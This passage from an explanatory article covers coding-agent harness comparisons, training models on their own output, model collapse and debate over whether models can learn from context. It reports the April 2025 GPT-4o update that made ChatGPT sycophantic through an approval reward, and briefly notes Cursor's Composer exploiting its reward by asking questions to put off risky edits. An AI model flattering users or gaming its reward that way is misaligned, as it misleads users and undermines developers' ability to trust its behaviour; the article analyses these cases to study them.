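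*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similarly small effect for harnesses. Three models attempted 642 coding tasks in three harnesses. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7%, and the choice of harness 0.3%. These percentages depend on what was compared, and adding a much weaker fourth model would have raised the share explained by the choice of model.

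Other comparisons find much larger effects. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), scores for the same small Qwen model differed by up to 24.3 points across seven harnesses. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), a MiniMax model scored 18.0 points higher in the OpenCode harness than in DeepAgents, and the best harness changed from model to model. Some of these differences may come from how well the researchers connected each harness to the test. Liu and Han point out that one harness in Claw-SWE-Bench scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

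The harness seems to matter most when it determines whether the model gets the information it needs at all. This was true on BEAM-10M and probably also when Astra lost its reasoning after each action. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) created this situation deliberately by limiting a coding agent's context window to about 20,000 tokens. A harness that shortened old tool results and intervened when work stalled solved 72 of 169 tasks, compared with 43 for one that supplied the full conversation in order. When the context window is large enough, mature coding harnesses all let the model read files, run commands and see the results, so they have less left to differ on.

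### When model and harness are trained for each other

A crossed test treats the model and the harness as parts that can be swapped freely. This works less well when a developer trained the model for a particular harness.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Composer 2.5's simulated training used a harness that matched Cursor's own. On an index of coding tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, Composer scored 63 in Cursor's harness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 scored 65 in Codex, but both scored below Composer in Cursor's harness. So Composer ranks first of the three when they all use Cursor's harness, and third when each uses its own developer's. The article gives no score for Composer in a rival's harness, and an outsider would struggle to measure one because Cursor offers the model only through its own product.

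*Orchard* (2026) reports that small models trained on records of work in one coding harness solved 53.5–57.9% of tasks in that harness, but only 19.0–28.0% in a different one. Starting from a matched pair, changing only the model or only the harness would therefore lower the score by at least 25 points, while changing both to another matched pair would leave it within about 4 points of where it began. Averaging over the two orders in which the parts could be changed would credit each with a gain or loss of a few points, which would badly misdescribe how heavily each depends on the other. The low scores reflect unfamiliar tool formats and conventions, so they are weak evidence of what either part contributes when used as intended.

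The training method affects how much a model depends on its harness. *DCAS* (2026) found that every fine-tuned model it tested got worse in at least one harness it hadn't trained in, including one trained on records in several formats, while the original models varied less. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a model trained to imitate recorded work produced valid submissions 17.7% of the time in an unfamiliar harness, compared with 83.9% for the same base model trained by reinforcement learning. Learning from the results of its own attempts may teach a model more about the task and less about the exact format of the records, but two models are little evidence for a general rule.

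Qu and colleagues went further by updating the model and harness in turn. In each round, they trained the model in the current harness. A language model then reviewed how the trained model had done on separate tasks and rewrote the harness's instructions for the next round. On an internal test of phone tasks, the original model scored 82.7% alone and 84.2% with a harness. After four rounds of updates, the model and harness together scored 88.5%. On MCPMark, a general test of tool use, the corresponding scores were 38.0%, 42.3% and, after three rounds, 47.0%.

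It isn't clear how to divide the last four or five points in each case between the model and the harness. The instructions shaped the attempts from which the weights learned, so part of the harness's contribution is now in the weights. The later instructions were written in response to the trained model's mistakes, so training also contributed to the harness. Running the final model in the original harness would measure its performance there, but wouldn't remove the harness's earlier influence on the weights. The experiment also has no comparison model trained for as long in an unchanged harness, so some of the gain may come simply from more training.

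*CoTrace* (2026) tries to attribute each gain to the model or the harness as it occurs. It accepts a new harness only if it solves more tasks with the current model, and a new model only if it solves more in the current harness. With reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model went from solving 78 of 102 tasks to solving 90, with 5 of the added tasks coming from harness updates and 7 from model updates. These counts reflect only one order of changes. A model update that added three tasks after a harness change might have added none before it, just as the model in the invented example adds 15 or 25 points depending on the order.

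OpenAI makes a related objection to ARC Prize's Standard harness. It says it trains and deploys its models with their reasoning preserved, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests them in conditions they weren't trained for. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Using the same rules for every model makes a test repeatable, but it can favour models whose training suits those rules.

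### Do models absorb their harnesses?

The opposite view is that the harness matters less with each generation, because new models learn to do what the harness used to do for them. In 2022, for example, researchers found that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers to many problems. Developers have since trained models to reason at length without being asked, and the instruction has lost most of its value.

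*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested when this kind of absorption is possible. It trained "student" models to reproduce the results of a fixed "teacher", a model working inside a harness. Large enough students matched the teacher and eventually outperformed it. A larger model can therefore replace a smaller one and its harness, at least on the problems studied. This is roughly what happens when a developer releases a larger model.

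Coding tests provide some support. In leaderboard results in *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the elaborate OpenHands harness beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 points with a stronger model. Liu and Han found that the choice of harness made almost no difference with Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 37 of their 45 hardest tasks in mini-SWE-agent, 36 or 37 in Claude Code and 38 in OpenCode. Claude Opus 5 also stayed within one task of its usual score when they removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, when they removed its command line, and when they used a Claude Code release from a year earlier.

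Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness with one fixed model. Later releases did not fix significantly more bugs, although they used nearly twice as many tokens. Because the model's weights never changed, this is not evidence of absorption, but it does suggest that an early version of the harness already provided most of the benefit. With only 50 tasks per release, the study could easily have missed a modest gain.

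A shrinking gap between harnesses can also mean that a test has become too easy. If a model already solves nine tasks in ten, no harness can add more than 10 points. Hu and colleagues found the reverse pattern on two less settled kinds of work, writing whole programs and doing open-ended jobs with existing repositories. On these, stronger models gained from the more complex harness, while weaker ones couldn't use it reliably. On the program-writing test, adding a set of components to mini-SWE-agent raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 7.4 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 6.2.

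Weights also can't take over some of a harness's functions, because even better weights can't supply information that is in neither the training data nor the context window. Claude Opus 5 scored only 20.5% on BEAM-10M without a memory harness, even with a million-token context window, because most of the history never reached the model. Astra was the strongest model ARC Prize had tested on ARC-AGI-3, and it still gained at least 36 points from keeping its reasoning.

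Once a model has learned a skill, comparing harnesses no longer shows where the skill came from. Suppose users keep typing corrections such as "use make test here", and the toolmaker adds code that looks up each project's test command. If the next model learns to look up the command by itself, it would do equally well with or without that code, and the toolmaker could delete it. The skill would then seem to come from the model alone, even though it began with users' corrections.

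## When does the loop teach the wrong lessons?

A retraining loop can spread mistakes the same way it spreads useful corrections. What a model learns depends on which records reach training and how training scores them. The simplest case is one in which nothing selects the records.

### Training on unselected output

A language model gives each possible next token a probability and then draws one at random. Suppose a developer collects samples from a model and trains the same model to make those samples more likely. If $p_\theta(v)$ is the probability of option $v$, the average push on the weights is

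$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v)\right] = \sum_v p_\theta(v)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(v)}{p_\theta(v)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_v p_\theta(v) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Rare options turn up less often than common ones but change the model more each time. The two effects cancel, so on average the model learns nothing.

This holds only if the developer samples at a temperature of 1. Temperature is a setting, $T$, that raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability. Suppose a coding agent runs `pytest` with probability 0.6 and `make test` with probability 0.4. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. If the retrained model reproduces those proportions and the developer samples at 0.5 again, they become 0.84 and 0.16. Two more rounds take `pytest` above 99%,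 even if `make test` was the right command. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even.

Now suppose the developer keeps only the sessions in which the tests ran properly, which happens 20% of the time with `pytest` and 90% of the time with `make test`. The kept sessions contain the two commands in the ratio $0.6 \times 0.2$ to $0.4 \times 0.9$, so one round of selection raises the share of `make test` from 40% to 75%. The new information came from the projects, where the two commands succeeded at different rates. A user's correction can also supply new information.

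Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) start from the same derivation in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, but they report that all six models they tested improved after training on their own solutions, without any check that the solutions were correct. Each model had written one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. The largest gain took a Qwen model from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.

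The key step was to change the temperature and cut off unlikely tokens when sampling. The cut-off removes stray alternatives at points in a program where only one token makes sense, but keeps most of the workable options where there are several. Adjusting the temperature of the original Qwen model without retraining never raised its score above 43.5%. In another test, about 62% of the training samples contained no usable code, but the model still reached 48.1%.

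Samples that bad can't have taught the model much about programming, so the training probably helped it make better use of ability it already had. The experiment also covers only one round, and repeated rounds can go badly.

### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested what happens when each model in a series trains on text generated by the one before. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the 64 tokens that follow each block, and trained the next model on its output.

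When each generation of the model trained only on text produced by the previous one, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, and a score of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

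Shumailov and colleagues call this degeneration model collapse. Rare material disappears first, and later generations lose most of their variety. The main cause is that every training set is finite. If a pattern appears once in a thousand samples on average, a set of 1,000 samples has a $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$ chance of missing it, and the next model then has no example to learn it from. The limits of the network and the training procedure add errors.

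Some of the decline may come from the experiment's use of beam search to generate text. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it should sharpen the distribution much as a low temperature does.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers usually keep their old data when they collect more. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. When they replaced the previous data with each model's output, errors rose with every generation, faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1. When they added the output to all the earlier data instead, errors stayed level or fell.

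They also proved a result for a much simpler kind of model, linear regression. If $c$ is the error of the first model, the error after $n$ generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = c\,n \qquad \text{and} \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c \approx 1.64\,c.$$

After ten generations, the error is ten times the original if each new batch of data replaces the last, but about 1.55 times if the batches accumulate. Accumulating limits the error because the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data, so each new batch's noise has less effect than the one before.

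Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as collapse. Keeping old data stops the error from growing without limit, but the error can still end up 64% higher than at the start. In a test with images of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors kept rising slowly even when data accumulated, and the images lost details such as glasses. Unlike real developers, however, they added no new human data after the start of any experiment.

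Later work has not settled how much synthetic data is too much. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes keeping some human data as a simple remedy, while *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when training uses synthetic data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model's progress. This is compatible with the reply, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* reports the more hopeful result that successive simple linear networks can settle on well-structured data.

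### Filtering a model's own code

Code seems safer than stories because a computer can check it. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four small code models on their own programs for five rounds. In each round, the model wrote solutions to a fixed set of prompts, then trained on 5,000 solutions chosen by a filter. Some filters were fixed external checks, such as whether the program compiled. In the others, the model scored its own solutions and kept the top quarter.

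The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a test of short programming tasks. For each model it gives the external check and the self-review method that finished with the highest score.

| Model | Start | No review | Best external check | Best self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
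| Code Llama (7B) | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model got much worse under every regime. Training on unselected output should have left the weights unchanged on average, but that result assumes unlimited samples and tiny updates. These models trained for 3,000 steps on 5,000 programs each round, which probably gave them ample opportunity to learn random quirks of the sample.

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external verification. Their theoretical argument is good. If $r(c)$ is the chance that a reviewer accepts program $c$, the accepted programs follow the distribution

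$$q(c) = \frac{p_\theta(c)\,r(c)}{\sum_{c'} p_\theta(c')\,r(c')}.$$

If the reviewer gives the same score to everything the model is likely to write, $r$ cancels and $q = p_\theta$, so the review changes nothing. Something close to this happened in one self-review method, whose acceptance scores rose while the programs became less correct.

The scores support the conclusion less well. Self-review beat the external checks on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, and on a second test, two models did best with no review. The external checks were also weak. For the Qwen model, requiring programs to compile raised the share of accepted code that ran from 33.4% to 89.8%, but none of the filters tested whether a program did what the prompt asked, as a coding agent's test suite is meant to. The experiment therefore shows that weak filters don't prevent decline when no human data comes in, but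 leaves open whether good tests would.

### When the model changes what people write

Continuing to train on human data doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who use a model start to write differently. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions affect the data they later train on. A traffic app, for instance, changes the traffic by sending drivers down the road it predicts will be clear.

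Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's loss on an example $z$. Each retraining picks the model that fits the data produced under the last one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right].$$

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this settles on a stable model if

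$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data can shift per unit change in the model. The curvature $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Roughly, the data must not react too strongly to the model. The proof needs a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which large neural networks don't have, so the condition is only a guide for language models.

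Suppose a developer trains each version of a coding model to write as many comments per function as its users' finished code contains. Programmers working alone write one comment per function. When they use the model, they add one of their own and keep a fraction $e$ of the model's, so the next version writes

$$x_{t+1} = 1 + e\,x_t.$$

With squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is $e < 1$. If $e = 0.5$ and the first version writes one comment, later versions write 1.5, 1.75 and 1.88, and the number settles at 2. If $e = 1.2$, they write 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and the number reaches about 32 after the tenth retraining. An $e$ above 1 would mean that users keep all of the model's comments and add more in response, perhaps to match what looks like the project's style.

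Even the stable case can mislead a developer. At 2 comments per function, the model matches its users' code exactly, and no test on current data would show a problem, even though the code has twice as many comments as people would write on their own. To detect the excess, the developer would need code written without the model, which is getting scarcer, judging by the rise of vibe coding in SWE-chat. As people keep more of a model's output unchanged, $e$ gets closer to 1.

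### Approval and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people excessively, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful alone, including an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

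Adding a reasonable signal can have this effect even if the main one stays the same. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.80 on the main signal and gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time, while a flattering answer scores 0.70 and gets one 75% of the time. If approval has weight $w$, flattery earns the higher total when

$$0.70 + 0.75w > 0.80 + 0.60w, \quad \text{or} \quad w > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Training favours candour below that weight, but slightly above it, training favours flattery on every question like this one. The numbers are invented to illustrate how a small adjustment to a reward could change behaviour a lot.

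OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard offline tests looked good, and in an A/B test the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

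The A/B test failed because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward had trained the model to give answers that users liked. Such a test favours a change that pleases users even if it harms them. Cursor's Composer learned to exploit a similar gap in its reward by asking questions to put off risky edits.

Users also helped expose the problem. People who had approved of individual answers could still object to the model's overall behaviour once they had seen enough of it, and many did so in public. A milder change might have escaped notice, since each flattering answer would have seemed friendly. The diagnosis comes from OpenAI, which did not publish a version of the model trained without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift that data caused.

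### Missing users and uniform writing

Feedback comes only from people who still use the product. Suppose half of a coding agent's users are professionals and half are beginners, and that 90% of the professionals but only 70% of the beginners stay from one version to the next. If nobody new joins, beginners make up 22% of users after five versions. If beginners are also harder to please, average approval rises even if the model doesn't improve. Dropouts could also explain the veterans' higher success rate in Anthropic's comparison.

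Retraining can make this worse. As beginners leave, fewer of their corrections reach the training data, so the next version suits them less well and more of them leave. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) showed that a model that at first serves two groups equally well can become unfair in this way just because its developer keeps minimising the average error.

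The users who stay may also become more alike. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, modelled writers who each mix a preferred style $r_i$ with the style $q$ of a shared model. If everyone gives the model the same weight $\lambda$, writer $i$ ends up at

$$p_i = (1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda q,$$

and any two writers differ by

$$p_i - p_j = (1-\lambda)(r_i - r_j).$$

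The model's style drops out of the second equation. Users' styles become closer because everyone relies on the same model. Retraining on their text moves everyone towards a different common style but doesn't bring them any closer together.

For example, one programmer might prefer functions of 10 lines and another 30, while the model writes 40. If each programmer gives the model a weight of 0.8, they end up writing 34 and 38 lines. If the developer keeps retraining the model on their code, the model settles at 20 lines and they write 18 and 22. In both cases, the gap between the programmers shrinks from 20 lines to 4.

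A personalised model preserves more of the difference. If half of the feedback that updates each programmer's model comes from that programmer and half from the whole group, the gap grows to about 6.7 lines. If all of it comes from that programmer, the gap returns to the original 20 lines.

The result depends on everyone relying on the model equally. When Thejaswi and colleagues let reliance vary in their simulations, retraining a shared model did reduce variety further. They did not fit the simulations to data on real writers, and the simulations cover style, not ideas. Uniformity can also be useful, such as when a team follows a style guide. But Thejaswi and colleagues argue that people will still tend to conform too much when variety matters, because each writer benefits from sounding polished while everyone shares the loss of variety.

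### Which safeguards work?

Keeping human data has the best experimental support. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, keeping 10% of the original text was enough to prevent most of the damage, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues got good results by never discarding any. But both experiments used tiny models that learned by imitation, so the right proportion for a large coding model is unknown. A developer also has to know which data is human. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies share information about where text came from, but say it is unclear how anyone could track generated text at scale. Text from before 2022 avoids this problem but contains nothing about newer tools.

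Some evidence from live products supports selection by people. Dong and colleagues trained on programmers' corrections, which also raised acceptance among outside users. This is much better evidence than a fall in training error, although acceptance is still a form of approval.

Automated reviewers can handle far more data than people can, but they need regular comparison with an outside standard. Song and colleagues put a limit on the damage that a slightly wrong reviewer can do. If its acceptance rate is always within $\varepsilon$ of the external standard's, and the standard accepts at least a share $z_0$ of the model's output, the two sets of accepted programs differ by at most

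$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{z_0}$$

on a scale from 0 to 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $z_0 = 0.4$, that is 0.1. The catch is that the reviewer must be close to the standard on every program, and spot checks can't establish that. The limit also gets weaker as the model gets worse, because the standard then accepts less of its output.

Release tests should measure something that training does not reward. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' impressions. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. The drop is encouraging, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the test and the training score may miss the same kinds of sycophancy.

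A model that is retrained often should be compared with a fixed older version. If Cursor shipped a checkpoint every five hours and each was 0.1% worse than the last, comparing consecutive checkpoints would not detect the decline, but after a month the model would be about 13% worse. A group of users who keep the old version, or work without the model, would also show how far users' habits have drifted. Such groups are hard to recruit, as METR found in its second experiment.

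To account for users who leave, a developer can survey them or give more weight to the groups that the model serves worst. Hashimoto and colleagues tried the second approach on a text-completion task and found that it made the minority group of users more satisfied. However, this method also gives more weight to unusual examples that are errors.

OpenAI could restore the old version quickly because it still had the previous weights. The rollback also removed everything useful in the update, because one bad lesson is harder to delete from a model's weights than a line is from AGENTS.md. Nor can a rollback undo the model's influence on what people have already written, some of which may be in the next training set.

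## Can retraining between versions replace learning by the model itself?

If a developer can keep its models from learning the wrong lessons during retraining, it may not matter that each version stops learning when it is released. Human knowledge has grown in a somewhat similar way. Nobody lives long enough to rediscover what earlier generations worked out, so each generation learns what it can and teaches the next, which starts from a better position.

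In an online discussion, a critic challenged Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies how brains learn, on this question. The critic accepted that current models can't learn over a lifetime as a person does, but doubted that this would limit how much successive versions could come to know. The critic imagined a million copies of a future Claude Opus 9 each gathering a week of experience, which Anthropic would use a month later to pretrain Opus 10.

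A million weeks is about 19,000 years, so the lineage would have plenty of experience to draw on. But the copies would gather it in parallel, so unless they shared notes, no copy could build on what another had found earlier in the week. With monthly releases, the weights could build on earlier results only twelve times a year. The comparison with human history also leaves out the learning that individuals did before making their discoveries. The people who added most to human knowledge usually spent years on their subject first, which changed their brains and enabled them to find what teaching later passed on.

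### Would mistakes accumulate?

Byrnes pointed out that Opus 9 could equally well choose data for its own further training, and said that the two stories are equivalent. Either way, the model has to improve by training on what it has produced, so his objection doesn't depend on the interval between versions.

Training on everything it writes won't achieve this, since unselected output adds no information on average. Byrnes considered a more sensible procedure, in which the model thinks about a problem for a while, writes up its conclusions and trains only on the write-up. He thought this might work a little. But some of the conclusions would be wrong, and training would make the model confident in them. The model would then draw more wrong conclusions from these and train on those too. He expects such a model to get worse in the long run.

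His critic replied that this describes a model working alone with its own text. Agents that do real work can run experiments and ask people to review the results, and a developer can train on the results that hold up. A schoolchild given the lab notebooks of a million graduate students wouldn't become a scientist, the critic said, but scientists turn such notebooks into papers, then reviews, textbooks and problem sets, and people do learn from those.

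A simple calculation shows how good the checks would have to be. Suppose that version $t$ holds $e_t$ false beliefs, that each one leads to $b$ more before the next round of training, and that $a$ further mistakes come from elsewhere. If checks remove a share $c$ of all of them, then

$$e_{t+1} = (1-c)\left[(1+b)\,e_t + a\right].$$

The number of false beliefs stays bounded only if $c > b/(1+b)$. If every four false beliefs produce one more, $b$ is 0.25 and the checks must catch more than 20% of false beliefs. With $a = 100$ and checks that catch 30%, the number settles at 560. If the checks catch only 10%, the number grows by at least 12.5% with every version.

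These numbers are invented, but the formula depends on the easily missed assumption that the checks also cover old beliefs. A filter that checks only new training data leaves existing errors in the weights, where they continue to produce more. A model that keeps fine-tuning itself carries its errors forward, while a successor that starts from random weights inherits only the errors still in its training data, which the developer can remove.

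How much the checks catch depends on the subject. In programming, tests catch many errors, though they can mislead, as they did when `pytest` ran without a database. In mathematics, software can verify a formal proof. Byrnes answers that people invented mathematics long before such software existed, so they must have some other way to tell good ideas from bad ones, and he doubts that language models have it. His objection is therefore strongest for a closed system of models with no outside correction. It is less decisive for real lineages, which get corrections from users, test results and new human writing, but those corrections also mean that the model isn't making the progress by itself.

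### Why a long context might not be enough

Retraining would have less to do if each version could learn deeply with its weights frozen, in a long context window, and training only had to store the results. Byrnes has argued at length that this won't work. His examples of real learners are the human brain and AlphaZero, a program that became an expert at board games by playing against itself. Both make permanent changes to their own parameters, and both can keep building on what they learned before. His argument goes roughly as follows:

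1. Take a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights as it improves over a million steps.
2. Train a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the program's moves throughout that period. Then freeze the transformer's weights.
3. The transformer may be able to copy the player at the levels of skill it saw. To copy the next ten million moves, it would have to work out how the player's weights would change, using only the temporary activity inside a network whose own weights are fixed.
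4. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could find the player's learning rule and run it. A real transformer is limited to what transformers can compute, and Byrnes considers it unrealistic to expect one to run a different learning algorithm for millions of steps.
5. The only practical way to get the results of a long course of learning is therefore to go through it, with weights that change.

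On this view, a model can imitate a person who has just spent a month studying introductory category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but not the years-long process of creating a field that is absent from the training data. Byrnes says this point is narrow and doesn't imply that language models are stupid or could never become superintelligent.

The argument applies only to how far each version can get before the next training run. Retraining does change the weights, so if a version could take even one small step beyond its training, the developer could train that step into the weights and the next version could start from there. To rule out progress through retraining, Byrnes also needs his other objection, that errors would accumulate faster than discoveries.

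### The linear algebra test

Byrnes often illustrates the limit with a thought experiment. A developer removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then puts linear algebra textbooks into the context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't directly answer, or take the subject further.

His reason is that a transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, each working on the results of the one before. The concepts of linear algebra also build on each other. Eigenvectors, for example, make little sense to someone who doesn't know what multiplying by a matrix does. A model that has to work out each concept from the text may run out of layers before it reaches the concept it needs. Its weights don't change between tokens, so it faces the same problem again at the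 next one. A student with the same books learns as she reads, so a page that meant nothing to her at first might be easy two months later.

Another participant in the discussion objected that the model can write itself better explanations. It can write out an insight computed in its last layers, and its first layers can process those words on the next pass. If the model has $L$ layers and writes $T$ tokens, the chain of computation can be up to $T \times L$ steps long. A well-chosen explanation could let the early layers quickly pick up an insight that took a lot of work to find. The network also keeps intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and the objector thought these could serve much the same purpose as updated weights. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing explanations that help it. The objector agreed that current models would fail the test, but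 thought further scaling might be enough for models to pass it.

Byrnes answered that such an explanation is just another page of the textbook. The model still has only one pass to interpret the whole page before it writes the next token, and he doesn't believe any textbook could explain eigenvectors that quickly to a reader who knows no linear algebra. The stored results help only partly, because a layer can use what lower layers computed about earlier tokens but not what higher layers computed.

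The disagreement can be stated precisely. Let $d(x)$ be the number of successive steps the model needs to get from a text $x$ to a usable grasp of the concept. The objector needs there to be some text, among all those the model could find or write, for which

$$d(x) \le L.$$

Byrnes thinks no such text exists for a subject as deep as linear algebra, but the objector thinks one may exist and that training could teach a model to write it. The objector also doubts that automating AI research would require anything so deep, since fields such as statistics and machine learning already have well-developed concepts that were covered in the model's training.

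*From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a method like the one the objector had in mind. Two agents, a Challenger and a Reasoner, each build up a short skill file about an unfamiliar document, with no change to the weights and no outside feedback. The model then reads the Reasoner's file along with the document before attempting new tasks.

### Two experiments on learning from context

Parts of this argument can be tested. Researchers can withhold a subject from training, see how well a model learns it in context, and check whether larger models or self-written explanations help. Byrnes said that nobody had run the linear algebra test, but *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports something close to it.

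The researchers' main model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, when there were no digital computers. The researchers gave a series of models trained on such text a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, then asked them to write new ones for problems in HumanEval, a basic programming test. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The models did far worse than otherwise identical ones trained on the web. Every correct program was either very simple, such as one line that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the examples included a function that encodes text by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

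Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, points out that a clever person brought from the 1930s to the present could easily learn Python, and concludes that Talkie can't really do so. Byrnes would predict this result. But the person would have a course of study and plenty of practice, while Talkie had only a handful of examples. Talkie is also weak by current standards, since its makers were still working towards a model at the level of GPT-3, which came out in 2020. And its results improved slowly but steadily with scale, as the objector would predict.

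The experiment also shows how hard it would be to run the linear algebra test properly. Although Levine and colleagues filtered their data by date, talkie still learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Removing a subject and everything that depends on it from modern text would be much harder than filtering by date.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on subjects that were new but less deep. Experts wrote 500 sets of background material containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have seen, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for a new product. On its *CL-bench* page, Epoch AI describes the aim as measuring learning from context rather than recall. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2%, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

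The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. A model solves a task only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, and the lists have an average of 16.6 items. If the items were independent and equally difficult, a model that satisfied 92% of them would solve only

$$0.92^{16.6} \approx 25\%$$

of the tasks. Since a model that misunderstands the material will probably miss several items at once, the true figure for GPT-5.1 is likely to be lower than 92%. Even so, it must have learned a good deal from the text. Developers have also released much stronger models since.

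Dou and colleagues found that many failures came from models ignoring what was in the context. This could be a kind of carelessness that better training would fix, or the models could be falling back on familiar concepts when the new ones make no sense to them, as Byrnes describes. The models did worst, at 11.8%, on tasks that required discovering a rule from data or reasoning about a simulated environment.

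A more decisive test would give two copies of a strong model the same withheld textbooks. One copy would have the books in its context window and could write unlimited notes, while the other would train on them. If only the trained copy could then use the subject, that would support Byrnes. If neither could, the difficulty would have little to do with frozen weights.

### Experience that only deployment provides

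Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, also argues that learning has to change the model's weights, but for a more practical reason. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, he says the big laboratories are betting that reinforcement learning on millions of checkable tasks will produce an agent that can learn whatever else it needs within a session.

The bet depends on what Patel calls grindability. Training works well only when thousands of copies of the model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. This is easy in programming, because a developer can copy a repository as often as necessary. It is harder on live websites, which Patel thinks helps explain why agents have been slower to learn to use them. Amazon, for example, would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Laboratories can get around this by building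 copies of popular sites. But nobody can copy an election, a court case or a new business and run it a thousand times, or replay it with one decision changed to find out what made the difference. The result may also take years to arrive.

For work of this kind, the useful information appears only when people use the model, and Patel says laboratories throw most of it away. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing goes to serving users and does almost nothing to improve the model. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting classroom exercises but has never had an internship.

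Patel also gives the counter-argument that long contexts could make all this unnecessary. New employees often take six months to become useful. If a context window could hold those six months of experience, the model could learn the job without changing its weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a similar case for combining context with good retrieval and memory files, comparing this to the way aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

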